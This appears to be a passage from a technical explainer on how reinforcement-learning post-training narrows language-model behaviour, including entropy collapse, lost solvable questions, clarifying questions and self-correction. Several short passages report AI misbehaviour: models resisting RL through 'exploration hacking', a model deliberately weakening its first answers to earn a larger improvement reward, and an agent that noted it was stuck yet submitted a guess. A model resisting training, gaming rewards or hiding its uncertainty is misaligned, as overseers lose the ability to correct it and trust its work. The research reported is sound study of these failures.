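The optimal policy under the reference penalty scales each reference probability by e^(r/β), so two responses with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model. In the math example with β = 0.1, wrong answers almost disappear, the common method rises from 49% to 98%, and the rare one rises from 1% to 2%.

The penalty can protect the rare method even when no rollout uses it. If the common method becomes too probable relative to the reference model, the penalty lowers its probability, which raises the probability of the other options. In the comparison by Plyusov and colleagues, adding the penalty to GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 72.0% and left pass@1 almost unchanged. Outside math, it raised pass@256 only from 55.9% to 60.0%, well below the untrained model's 70.7%.

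But the penalty preserves how often the reference model produced a response and adds no evidence about its value. A response with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero under any reward. An undervalued response can become too rare to sample, as when the optimal policy asks a clarifying question once in 200,000 cases instead of once in 10. Rad and colleagues show that if J is negative, the penalty keeps some good responses in use, but the policy settles at a higher rate of bad responses than the reference model.

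A stronger penalty would keep the assistant asking questions often enough for raters to see them. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the optimal assistant asks in 1.5% of cases. But the penalty limits the effect of correct feedback as much as that of mistaken feedback, so in the math example the same setting leaves wrong answers at 12%, compared with less than 0.01% when β is 0.1.

### Responses that share the same network

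Most of these derivations give every response its own score, which changes only through the update formula. A real network computes all its scores from the same weights, so rewarding one response also changes the scores of others. This generalization can help, as in the puzzle game, or hurt, as with the bees. The tail-miss formula and the equation for noisy checks include neither effect.

Plyusov and colleagues measured how training changed the probabilities of rare solutions in a real network. Before training, they used the model to generate 800 responses to each of 256 training problems, then selected the 1% of correct responses to which it assigned the lowest probability. GRPO with groups of eight reduced the typical probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in these responses by about half. The reduction was 17% with pairs and about 40% with groups of 32. The three group sizes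 ranked in the same order on pass@256.

Halving the probability of every token in a long response makes that exact wording extremely unlikely, but a model could still use the same method in other words. A language model judge also assessed how much the solution strategies varied among correct responses on four benchmarks. With groups of eight responses, F-GRPO produced more varied strategies than ordinary GRPO on all four.

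## Training runs that measure what language models stop producing

Plyusov and colleagues had to collect rare solutions before they could track them through training. Developers usually have no such collection, so they rely on broader measurements of how varied a model's responses are and how many problems it can still solve.

### Three measurements and what they miss

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If p is the probability of each token, then

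entropy = −(sum of p × ln p)

Researchers average token entropy over all the tokens in a sample of responses. The value is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, 0.33 if it splits its probability 90% to 10% between two tokens, and 0.69 if it splits it evenly. Measuring token entropy takes little computation and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it doesn't show which options became rare or whether they were any good. For example, entropy is 0.33 whether a model chooses the right one of two answers 10% or 90% of the time. The average also doesn't show where in the responses entropy changed. Most tokens in a long response are nearly certain, and the choice of method may depend on just a few tokens.

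Pass@k, which Plyusov and colleagues measured at k = 1 and k = 256, takes correctness into account, but averaging it over many problems can hide changes that cancel out. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 12 of 50 language questions before training and 12 after, but only 10 were the same. Pass@k also stays the same when a model loses one way of solving a problem and keeps another.

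Wu and colleagues compare models question by question. They sample the same number of responses from the model before and after training, and count a question as solved if any response is correct. A question counts as gained if only the later model solves it, and as lost if only the earlier model does. This can take thousands of responses per question, and the results for rarely solved questions still depend on luck. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in that many attempts. Two tests of the same model would disagree on that question about 47% of the time. These chance gains and losses would be equally common on average, so a large imbalance between gains and losses is still evidence that training changed which questions the model can solve.

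Sampling settings also affect which behaviors seem to disappear. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and then sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If training raises the adjusted probability of the model's first choice from 94% to 96%, the test never samples the alternatives, even though they still have 4% of the probability. Both pass@k and the question-by-question comparison count only correct answers, so neither would show that an assistant had stopped asking clarifying questions.

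### Runs in which entropy collapsed

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model of about 4 billion parameters that learned to answer questions with a search engine. Its token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. In a choice between two tokens, that would mean the probability of the less likely one fell from 4.7% to 1.3%. As the model's responses to the same question became more alike, they earned similar rewards, which left GRPO with little training signal. The run still looked healthy because it did not crash. Verma logged only the two endpoints and interpolated the curve between them, so the exact timing of the decline is uncertain.

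Entropy can fall much faster. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with GRPO. Entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. It collapsed in the same way in a strictly on-policy version, which made one update per batch of responses instead of eight.

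In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues trained Qwen-3 models on AppWorld, where a model writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps. At the best checkpoints, GRPO had reduced entropy by 64% in the 8B model and by 57% in the 32B model. Wu and colleagues found that entropy on math benchmarks fell by similar proportions in two 2025 models, from 0.37 to 0.16 in Skywork-OR1-7B and from 0.33 to 0.14 in AceReason-14B.

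Rewarding an already likely token concentrates the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely one spreads it out. A model with good initial training already favors many of the correct tokens, so feedback training usually narrows its distribution. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding errors can add to this narrowing. GRPO and similar methods often make several updates from one batch and use clipping to limit how far those updates can move each token's probability. Common training software rounded the logarithms of the probabilities to 16 bits, which on average made increases look larger than they were, so updates that favored rare tokens reached the upper limit too early.

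The rounding changed the outcome of clipping for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. But when the researchers removed it and also trained in a more precise number format, the 8-billion-parameter model's entropy rose rapidly under DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, instead of collapsing as before. Some reported collapses may therefore be partly software artifacts. The starting model also matters. RLOO, a strictly on-policy method, had kept more entropy than GRPO in the Qwen-3 runs on AppWorld, but with the older Qwen 2.5 32B its entropy collapsed rapidly, while a close relative of GRPO avoided rapid collapse.

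A model with very low token entropy can still give different responses to the same problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the GRPO model that Xu and colleagues evaluated succeeded in 26.7% of single attempts, but it solved 59.8% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. The two figures would be equal if the model had either always solved or never solved each problem.

### When lower entropy is an improvement

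If training raises a model's chance of choosing the right one of two answers from 50% to 90%, its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, as it should. If training raises that chance from 10% to 50%, its entropy rises by the same amount.

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a collapse premature only if entropy drops sharply while the average score for correct answers stops improving. Their software compares moving averages of both and raises an alarm after several positive checks in a row.

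This rule can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Scores also level off when a model has learned all it can from its tasks. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, the two versions of GRPO had the lowest entropy and the highest training rewards, which kept rising, so the rule would probably not have raised an alarm. Yet a method that kept entropy stable later did better on the benchmarks.

Petrenko and colleagues tested more directly whether a narrowed model can still learn. They trained Qwen-3-8B on either AIME-style problems or AppWorld, then continued training the best checkpoint on the other task. In both directions, models first trained with GRPO did significantly worse on the second task than models first trained with methods that preserved entropy. When AIME came first, the GRPO model had learned that task about as well as the others, scoring 45% on the 2024 AIME compared with their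 43% to 45%. A model can therefore do equally well on its current task and still be less able to learn from new feedback.

### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues applied their question-by-question comparison to eight pairs of models. They tested six pairs, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, science, factual questions, logic and programming. For these six, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 responses per math question and 1,024 or 2,048 per question in the other subjects. They tested the OLMo pair only on math, with 256 responses per question, and the OVR pair, whose models also process images, on visual math, with 8,192.

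| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
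| OVR 7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. The difference is small enough to be chance for the Phi-4 and OVR models, but far too large to be chance for ProRL. The original model already solved most of the questions, so more could be lost than gained, and the imbalance does not show that training destroys abilities more easily than it creates them. Version 2 of ProRL lost 6.8% of the questions the original model had solved and gained 5.7% of the rest. For OLMo, both rates are about 12%.

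The losses can grow as training continues. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO and tested it on the 675 problems of OlympiadBench, with 256 attempts at each. After 30 steps, the model solved 13 problems it hadn't solved before training but failed 22 that it had. After 300 steps, it had gained only 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% before training to 79.7%.

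They also measured the probability that the trained ProRL model assigned to solutions written by stronger models, which does not depend on luck in sampling. For 2024 AIME problems that the model no longer solved after ProRL training, the typical probability of a token in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions fell from 59% to 47%. It rose from 61% to 72% for OlympiadBench problems that the model solved only after training.

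Token entropy would not have revealed ProRL's losses, because it rose during training, from 0.44 to 0.52 on average. Wu and colleagues also calculated answer entropy, which applies the same formula to the final answers in 32 responses to a question. ProRL's answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, roughly equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. In DAPO-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both models' token choices became less predictable, but their responses reached the same final answers more often. Improved accuracy explains part of the fall in answer entropy, since ProRL's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, and a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers.

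Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the same dataset, supervised fine-tuning on examples gained 49 OlympiadBench problems and lost 25, while DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, gained 25 and lost 61. DAPO was often more accurate when the model had only one attempt. On the Minerva math benchmark, it scored 40.8% with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning, but with 256 attempts supervised fine-tuning led by 66.9% to 55.1%. An advantage of supervised fine-tuning is that its examples do not have to come from the model's current policy. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to avoid certain successful actions could resist reinforcement learning, while supervised examples quickly recovered the suppressed ability.

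### Does reinforcement learning narrow or expand abilities?

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning with automatic checks often improves pass@1 without increasing the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts, and sometimes reduces that number. "ProRL" argues that long training can expand a model's abilities, especially in areas where the original model is weak. Its method uses several measures to sustain exploration, such as periodically replacing the reference model so that the penalty for diverging from it does not hold the policy near its starting point.

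*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can expand a model's abilities. It attributes the limit of ordinary training to problems that require new ways of reasoning but provide no learning signal because the model never solves them. It proposes comparing the original and trained models at the same large number of attempts. The trained model's abilities have expanded if it solves problems that the original could not. If it only solves the same problems more often, training has mainly shifted probability toward solutions the original could already find.

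Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that ProRL was trained on. The table shows the share of questions that the original model and ProRL solved in one attempt and in the largest number of attempts tested.

| Task | Original, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts | Original, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
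| Boxnet, a planning task | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

Boxnet provides the best evidence of expansion. ProRL's lead over the original model grew from 7 percentage points with one attempt to 15 with 16,384. In graph coloring, the original model nearly caught up after thousands of attempts, which suggests that ProRL mostly made existing solutions more likely. But for a user who makes only one attempt, going from 0% to 88% is in practice a new ability.

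The family questions show the opposite. ProRL solved 84% of them in one attempt but only 88% in 1,024, so it failed every attempt on about an eighth of them. For any one of these, zero successes in 1,024 attempts puts the chance of a correct response below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A training group of eight responses would then include a correct one to reinforce at most 2.3% of the time.

The original model's success with many attempts may partly reflect guessing. A question about family relationships has few possible answers, so a model that varies its guesses will eventually find the right one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing correctly would almost certainly succeed at least once in 8,192 attempts. Because the test checks only the final answer, some of the questions that the model stopped solving after training may be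 ones it had previously answered by guessing.

Formatting can similarly exaggerate gains. The original model often wrote Reasoning Gym answers in a form that the automatic check rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters, while ProRL had learned the expected format in training. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, changes that the original evaluation of ProRL did not include. Some of the expansion measured in that original evaluation may therefore have come from ProRL learning how to format its answers.

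The two sides' conclusions are mostly compatible. Wu and colleagues' totals of gains and losses do not include the Reasoning Gym puzzles, where ProRL's clearest gains occurred. The same model can therefore expand its abilities on unfamiliar puzzles while losing more questions than it gains on benchmarks the original model already handled well. Total scores would not show this, and a gain on Boxnet does not help a model relearn a family question it can no longer answer.

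### Keeping entropy up

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a reward for higher entropy to the training objective. Verma found no fixed bonus size that worked for the search agent, because a small bonus did not stop the collapse and a large one made the output incoherent. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a fixed bonus caused entropy to grow out of control after about 400 steps. It raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks from 45.5% to 47.8%. On the 2024 AIME, however, it lowered pass@32 from 59.8% to 50.1%, so the model's more varied responses did not cover more correct solutions.

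Petrenko and colleagues stabilized the bonus by adjusting its size automatically and developed two alternatives. REPO-R gives extra reward to rare tokens in successful responses and reduces the penalty for rare tokens in unsuccessful ones. At its strongest setting, it increases the reward by 23% for a token with a probability of 1% and by 0.5% for a token with a probability of 90%. The setting becomes stronger when entropy is below its starting value and weaker when entropy is above it. ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster when entropy is low.

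The table shows their results with Qwen-3-32B on AppWorld. Each score is an average over three runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 6 percentage points.

| Method | Normal tasks completed | Harder tasks completed | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | 46% | −57% |
| GRPO with adjusted bonus | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| DAPO | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 78% | 58% | +102% |
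| RLOO | 77% | 61% | −36% |

All the methods that kept entropy from falling did better than GRPO. But RLOO did about as well as ADAPO despite losing over a third of its entropy, so entropy alone does not determine the result. On AIME problems, DAPO increased the same model's entropy by 519% but scored 43% on the 2024 test, while GRPO scored 51%.

Xu and colleagues developed OPEFO, which estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then strengthens the updates that raise it and weakens those that lower it until their effects balance. For example, if the decreases add up to three times the increases, OPEFO multiplies the increases by 1.5 and the decreases by 0.5. It reached 52.4% average accuracy and 62.4% pass@32 on the 2024 AIME. Strictly on-policy GRPO achieved most of the same improvement over ordinary GRPO, reaching 50.1% and 61.3%, even though its entropy collapsed.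 Xu and colleagues reported each method's checkpoint with the best benchmark average, which makes small differences less reliable.

Verma had the most success with Clip-Cov, a method that blocks updates for the small share of tokens that contribute most to the collapse. Verma set that share to 0.02%. A higher clipping limit had only delayed the collapse, but after Verma added Clip-Cov, the search agent's entropy oscillated and then settled.

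These remedies require different amounts of memory and time. An exact entropy bonus requires the probability of every possible token at every position, and vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens. Petrenko and colleagues had to move the 32-billion-parameter model to different hardware to fit this in memory. REPO-R needs only the probability of the token the model chose, which the software already calculates. Strictly on-policy methods must wait for new responses after every update, so large systems cannot generate responses and train at the same time. In the smaller setup used by Xu and colleagues, strictly on-policy training was slightly faster, at 149 seconds per batch compared with 158, because it made fewer updates.

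### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers can also return to a saved copy of the model from before the collapse. Tai and colleagues did this with a 9-billion-parameter agent that researches questions using web searches and images. When its entropy collapsed and its scores leveled off, they restored the model and the state of its training algorithm from step 20. They continued training with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run reached higher validation scores than the original.

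Because Tai and colleagues made all three changes at once, the result does not show how much the rollback contributed. The scores also depend on how long the agent can search. On one benchmark, the resumed model scored 42.3% with up to 75 rounds of tool use and 35.7% with up to 50.

Repeating steps is slow for such agents. Each step required 512 attempts at research tasks, which took 25.3 minutes on average to generate from step 6 onward. The five steps from 20 to 25 therefore add about two hours, not counting the updates or the abandoned part of the original run. Starting from the beginning would have taken far longer.

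A rollback can restore only behaviors that the model still produced at the saved checkpoint. In the DAPO run on OlympiadBench, 22 problems had already dropped out by step 30, so restoring the checkpoint from that step would not bring them back.

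## Training experiments on clarifying questions and self-correction

A model that drops one method of solving a math problem can still learn from its other attempts. Losing clarifying questions or revised answers does more damage, because these behaviors reveal errors that someone else would otherwise have to notice. A user's reply to a question can show that the model misunderstood the request, and a rater or an automatic check can compare a revised answer with the first one. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes clarifying questions as a way for an assistant to correct errors before it acts.

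### Preference training and questions in 2023

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) is an early study of how training affects such questions. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues looked at three "grounding acts" that people use to make sure they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgments such as "I see". They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and appeals for donations. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, a language model wrote its own reply to the same human conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then classified both the human and model replies.

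GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, was on average 77.5% less likely than people to use these acts. In the emotional-support conversations, 3% of human replies and none of GPT-3.5's were clarifying questions.

To look for a cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and saved ten copies during each. The first stage, supervised training on example conversations, had no detectable effect on how closely the model's use of grounding acts agreed with people's. During the second stage, DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, agreement fell as training continued. The correlation between training steps and agreement averaged −0.79, where −1 would be a perfectly steady decline.

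This figure shows how consistently agreement fell, but not by how much. Agreement measures whether the model used an act at the same points as people did, not how often it used the act. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20% of Mistral's replies after the first stage to 16% after the second, but acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19%. Clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, well within the margin of error. Mistral therefore did not stop asking clarifying questions, but the timing of its grounding acts matched people's less closely.

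Grounding acts did become less frequent in a set of Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. After training with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, grounding acts were 7.0% less frequent on average and agreement was 39.0% lower. With DPO, the declines were 12.1% and 42.5%.

A possible reason is that, in the preference pairs used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. This fits the first condition for a lasting error, that feedback undervalues a good behavior, although the count doesn't separate good questions from bad ones. The pairs were also fixed in advance, so the experiment can't test whether a model that asks less then cuts off its own feedback.

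Shaikh and colleagues also tried instructing GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of its replies to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but the model's choices of when to ask them matched people's slightly less than chance would predict.

### Rewarding questions directly

CIGAsk, the training method Li and colleagues developed in 2026, is meant to teach that judgment. Its main test uses questions about financial tables and text. In one query, the user asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, but the table lists amounts for both 2018 and 2019. The model can ask up to three questions before answering, and GPT-4o plays the user, who knows which year is meant. About 16% of the 1,952 test queries are ambiguous.

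After supervised training on about 1,300 conversations built around clarifying questions, Qwen2.5-7B still never asked one in the test. After further training using GRPO, with a reward based on how many words its final answer shared with the correct one, it asked clarifying questions on 8.7% of the ambiguous queries. With two added rewards, it did so on 87.3%.

The first added reward measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen reference model calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed. The reward is

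0.3 × ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the question earns 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. A vague question that gets an uninformative reply earns almost nothing. Li and colleagues cap the logarithm at 2, so a question can earn at most 0.6.

The second is an ambiguity bonus that depends on whether a query is labeled ambiguous or clear. On an ambiguous query, the model gains 0.3 if it asks and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear query, it loses 0.3 if it asks and gets no bonus for answering directly.

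| Training | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reward for the final answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and helpfulness of the reply | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Most of the increase in asking comes from the ambiguity bonus. The other reward mainly improves the quality of the questions. On queries where the model asked a question, the score was 0.768 with this reward and 0.700 without it. The full method also asks many unnecessary questions, which its headline figure doesn't show. Clear queries are about five times as common as ambiguous ones, so at these rates about 60% of the model's questions are about queries that needed no clarification.

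Freezing the reference model seems to matter a great deal. When the current policy calculated the probabilities instead, the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries and its answer score fell to 0.607. Li and colleagues attribute this to a reward that shifts as the policy changes. The shifting reward did worse than having no reward for helpful replies, since the ambiguity bonus without one had produced an asking rate of 76.3%.

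All these figures come from a single random seed, so some of the differences between rows may be chance. The overall result is better supported, because the same method also led two other models to ask about 81.3% and 71.2% of ambiguous queries, and about less than 5% of clear ones. A more serious limitation is that the bonus requires someone to label every training query as ambiguous or clear. The simulated user also has to reply sensibly. With a 3-billion-parameter model as the user, the rate of asking about ambiguous queries fell to 46.2%, and in a check of eight cases, only one of that model's replies matched the user's intended meaning. Good questions then get little reward because the replies are bad, much as happens when raters never see the next turn.

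SpeakRL, by Acikgoz and colleagues, instead rewards each clarifying question based on how a language model rates it on criteria such as relevance and clarity. The trained model gets no reward for completing the task, yet the share of tasks completed on a benchmark of bookings and similar requests rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. Judging questions directly avoids waiting for a final result, but makes the outcome depend on the judge's standard for a good question.

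### What a rate of 0% leaves open

The model could score 0% and still have some probability of asking a question, because the evaluations decoded greedily, choosing the most probable token at each step. A model that gave a question a 40% chance and a direct answer 60% every time would also score 0%. Even if the responses had been sampled at random, zero questions in the roughly 312 ambiguous test queries would only show, with 95% confidence, that the model asked less than about 1% of the time.

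Training sampled responses at random, so it could produce clarifying questions even though none appeared in the test. If 1% of responses were clarifying questions, 4.9% of five-rollout groups would contain at least one. Over 300 steps with 32 prompts each, that would give about 75 such groups for ambiguous queries. The ambiguity bonus also depends on these groups, because when all five rollouts answer directly, they all lose the same 0.3.

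A low rate of clarifying questions also doesn't prove that feedback removed the behavior. In this experiment, the rate on ambiguous queries was 0% after supervised training, before any reward, and rewarding final answers then raised it to 8.7%. Someone who tested only the finished model might have blamed reinforcement learning for the low rate. Supervised training may have caused the low starting point. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B asked clarifying questions on 32.9% of ambiguous queries when a prompt offered it the choice at each step. But it also asked them on 41.0% of clear queries, and the difference in prompts could explain part of the gap between 32.9% and 0%.

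### Agents that guess when information is missing

Clarifying questions matter more when a model works alone for a long time, since a wrong guess early can spoil all the later work. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed or obscured. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". In another, it must provide statistics about northern California schools, but the instructions name southern ones. The agent can ask a simulated person for help, but receives the missing information only if its question is about one of these gaps.

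The table shows how often models completed a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when they had to ask for it. "Gaps resolved" is the share of missing pieces that a model obtained by asking, and "relevant questions" is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap.

| Model | Tasks | Completed with full information | Completed when asking was necessary | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
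|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
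| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

These early 2026 models could do most of the tasks but seldom obtained everything they needed. In 45% of the cases the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted a solution anyway.

The results don't show why the models ask so few questions, because Trinh and colleagues had no versions from before feedback training for comparison. They point out that most agent benchmarks supply complete instructions, so an agent that guesses correctly scores the same as one that asks. If developers train agents on similar tasks, the training will rarely reward asking questions.

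The same researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 32B, to ask clarifying questions. The model gained 0.3 for a question about a real gap in the task and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had uncovered. Even without that final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. On new tasks, the trained model resolved more gaps, asked a larger share of relevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The puzzle game showed the same helpful kind of generalization, although each test here had only 30 tasks. Like CIGAsk, the method requires someone to know in advance what is missing from each training task.

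### Models that learned not to revise

A model can revise its answer without new information from the user. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash math problems, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. They gave the same instruction whether the first answer was right or wrong. Before self-correction training, revising lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

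They then trained the model on corrections it had generated itself. One method, STaR, kept the conversations in which a revision had succeeded. The other, Pair-SFT, paired wrong and right solutions to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave correct answers alone. The last two columns of the table show shares of all 500 test problems.

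| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

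With right-to-right examples, Pair-SFT produced a model whose second answer was never better or worse than its first. Comparisons of the texts showed that models trained on corrections often made no changes. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own. The outside examples taught it to fix mistakes it no longer made, although such examples can restore a missing behavior in other cases.

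Ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve the problem either. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second answer for being correct, both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped proposing different answers. They explain that, on the training problems, correcting the first answer earns the same reward as getting it right immediately and repeating it.

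A further reason may be that the untrained model revises badly. Its second-attempt accuracy was 41.4%, but it would have been 52.6% if the model had repeated its first answer every time. Accurate feedback therefore favors repetition as long as the model revises badly. But a model that always repeats itself produces no revisions, so it can't learn to revise well. A behavior can disappear like this even if every score is correct, because the scores measure the behavior's current value, not the value it would have after practice.

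### How SCoRe keeps revisions in the training data

Kumar and colleagues proposed a two-stage method called SCoRe. The first stage rewards only the model's second answer and uses a strong penalty to keep the first answer close to what the original model would have written. Improving the first answer doesn't increase the reward, so the model has to learn to make useful changes to it.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

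bonus = α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first answer)

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reimplements the method with α set to 10. The second answer then earns 11 for correcting a wrong first answer, 1 for repeating a right one, 0 for staying wrong, and −10 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Repeating a right answer therefore no longer earns as much as correcting a wrong one.

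After SCoRe training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, or 5.8% of all problems. The change in accuracy between attempts was −11.2 percentage points for the untrained model and +4.4 after training, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model had fewer wrong first answers to correct, but SCoRe still mostly taught it when to keep its first answer.

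Both stages seem to contribute. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points between attempts with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage, and 2.6 without the bonus. On 500 problems, though, the difference between 4.4 and 2.2 points is only 11 problems. Training on single answers gave the best first-attempt accuracy, 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% on the second attempt.

The gain was larger in code generation. Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 53.7% on its first attempt and 56.7% on its second. After training, it scored 52.4% and 64.6%.

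### What happened with smaller models

SCoRe's first stage can fail if a model hardly ever changes its answers to begin with. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried it with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the reward fell to zero. When this model's second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cho and colleagues think the penalty, meant to keep only the first answer from changing, therefore kept the second from changing too. Two further runs support this explanation, since training didn't collapse when they removed the penalty or when they first fine-tuned the model to write second answers that differed from its first.

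The paper's own method, CoCoS, leaves out the special penalty and scores each program by the share of tests it passes, so that partial improvements also count. The total reward is the second score minus half of the first. When the whole first score was subtracted instead, the model often gave a worse first answer, which left more room for improvement. Even with half subtracted, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1, while two right answers earn 0.5. In practice, first answers did not get worse. On a set of short programming problems, 45.0% of first answers and 54.2% of second answers were correct. The gain was smaller on a benchmark the model had not trained on, from 29.3% to 32.3%.

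A lack of underlying ability can cause the same failure. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied GRPO to models with little ability to reason in Korean, and the models did not learn to correct their wrong solutions in that language.

Abbasloo and Cheng examined a different kind of revision, in which someone argues for another answer. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B in several ways, with three seeds each, and tested them on 327 questions with challenges from 17 models. In the comparison below, every version received the same first answer and the same challenge. The last row for each model shows their own method, Self-Disagreement.

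| Model | Training | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Accepted a right challenge to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Single answers | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% |
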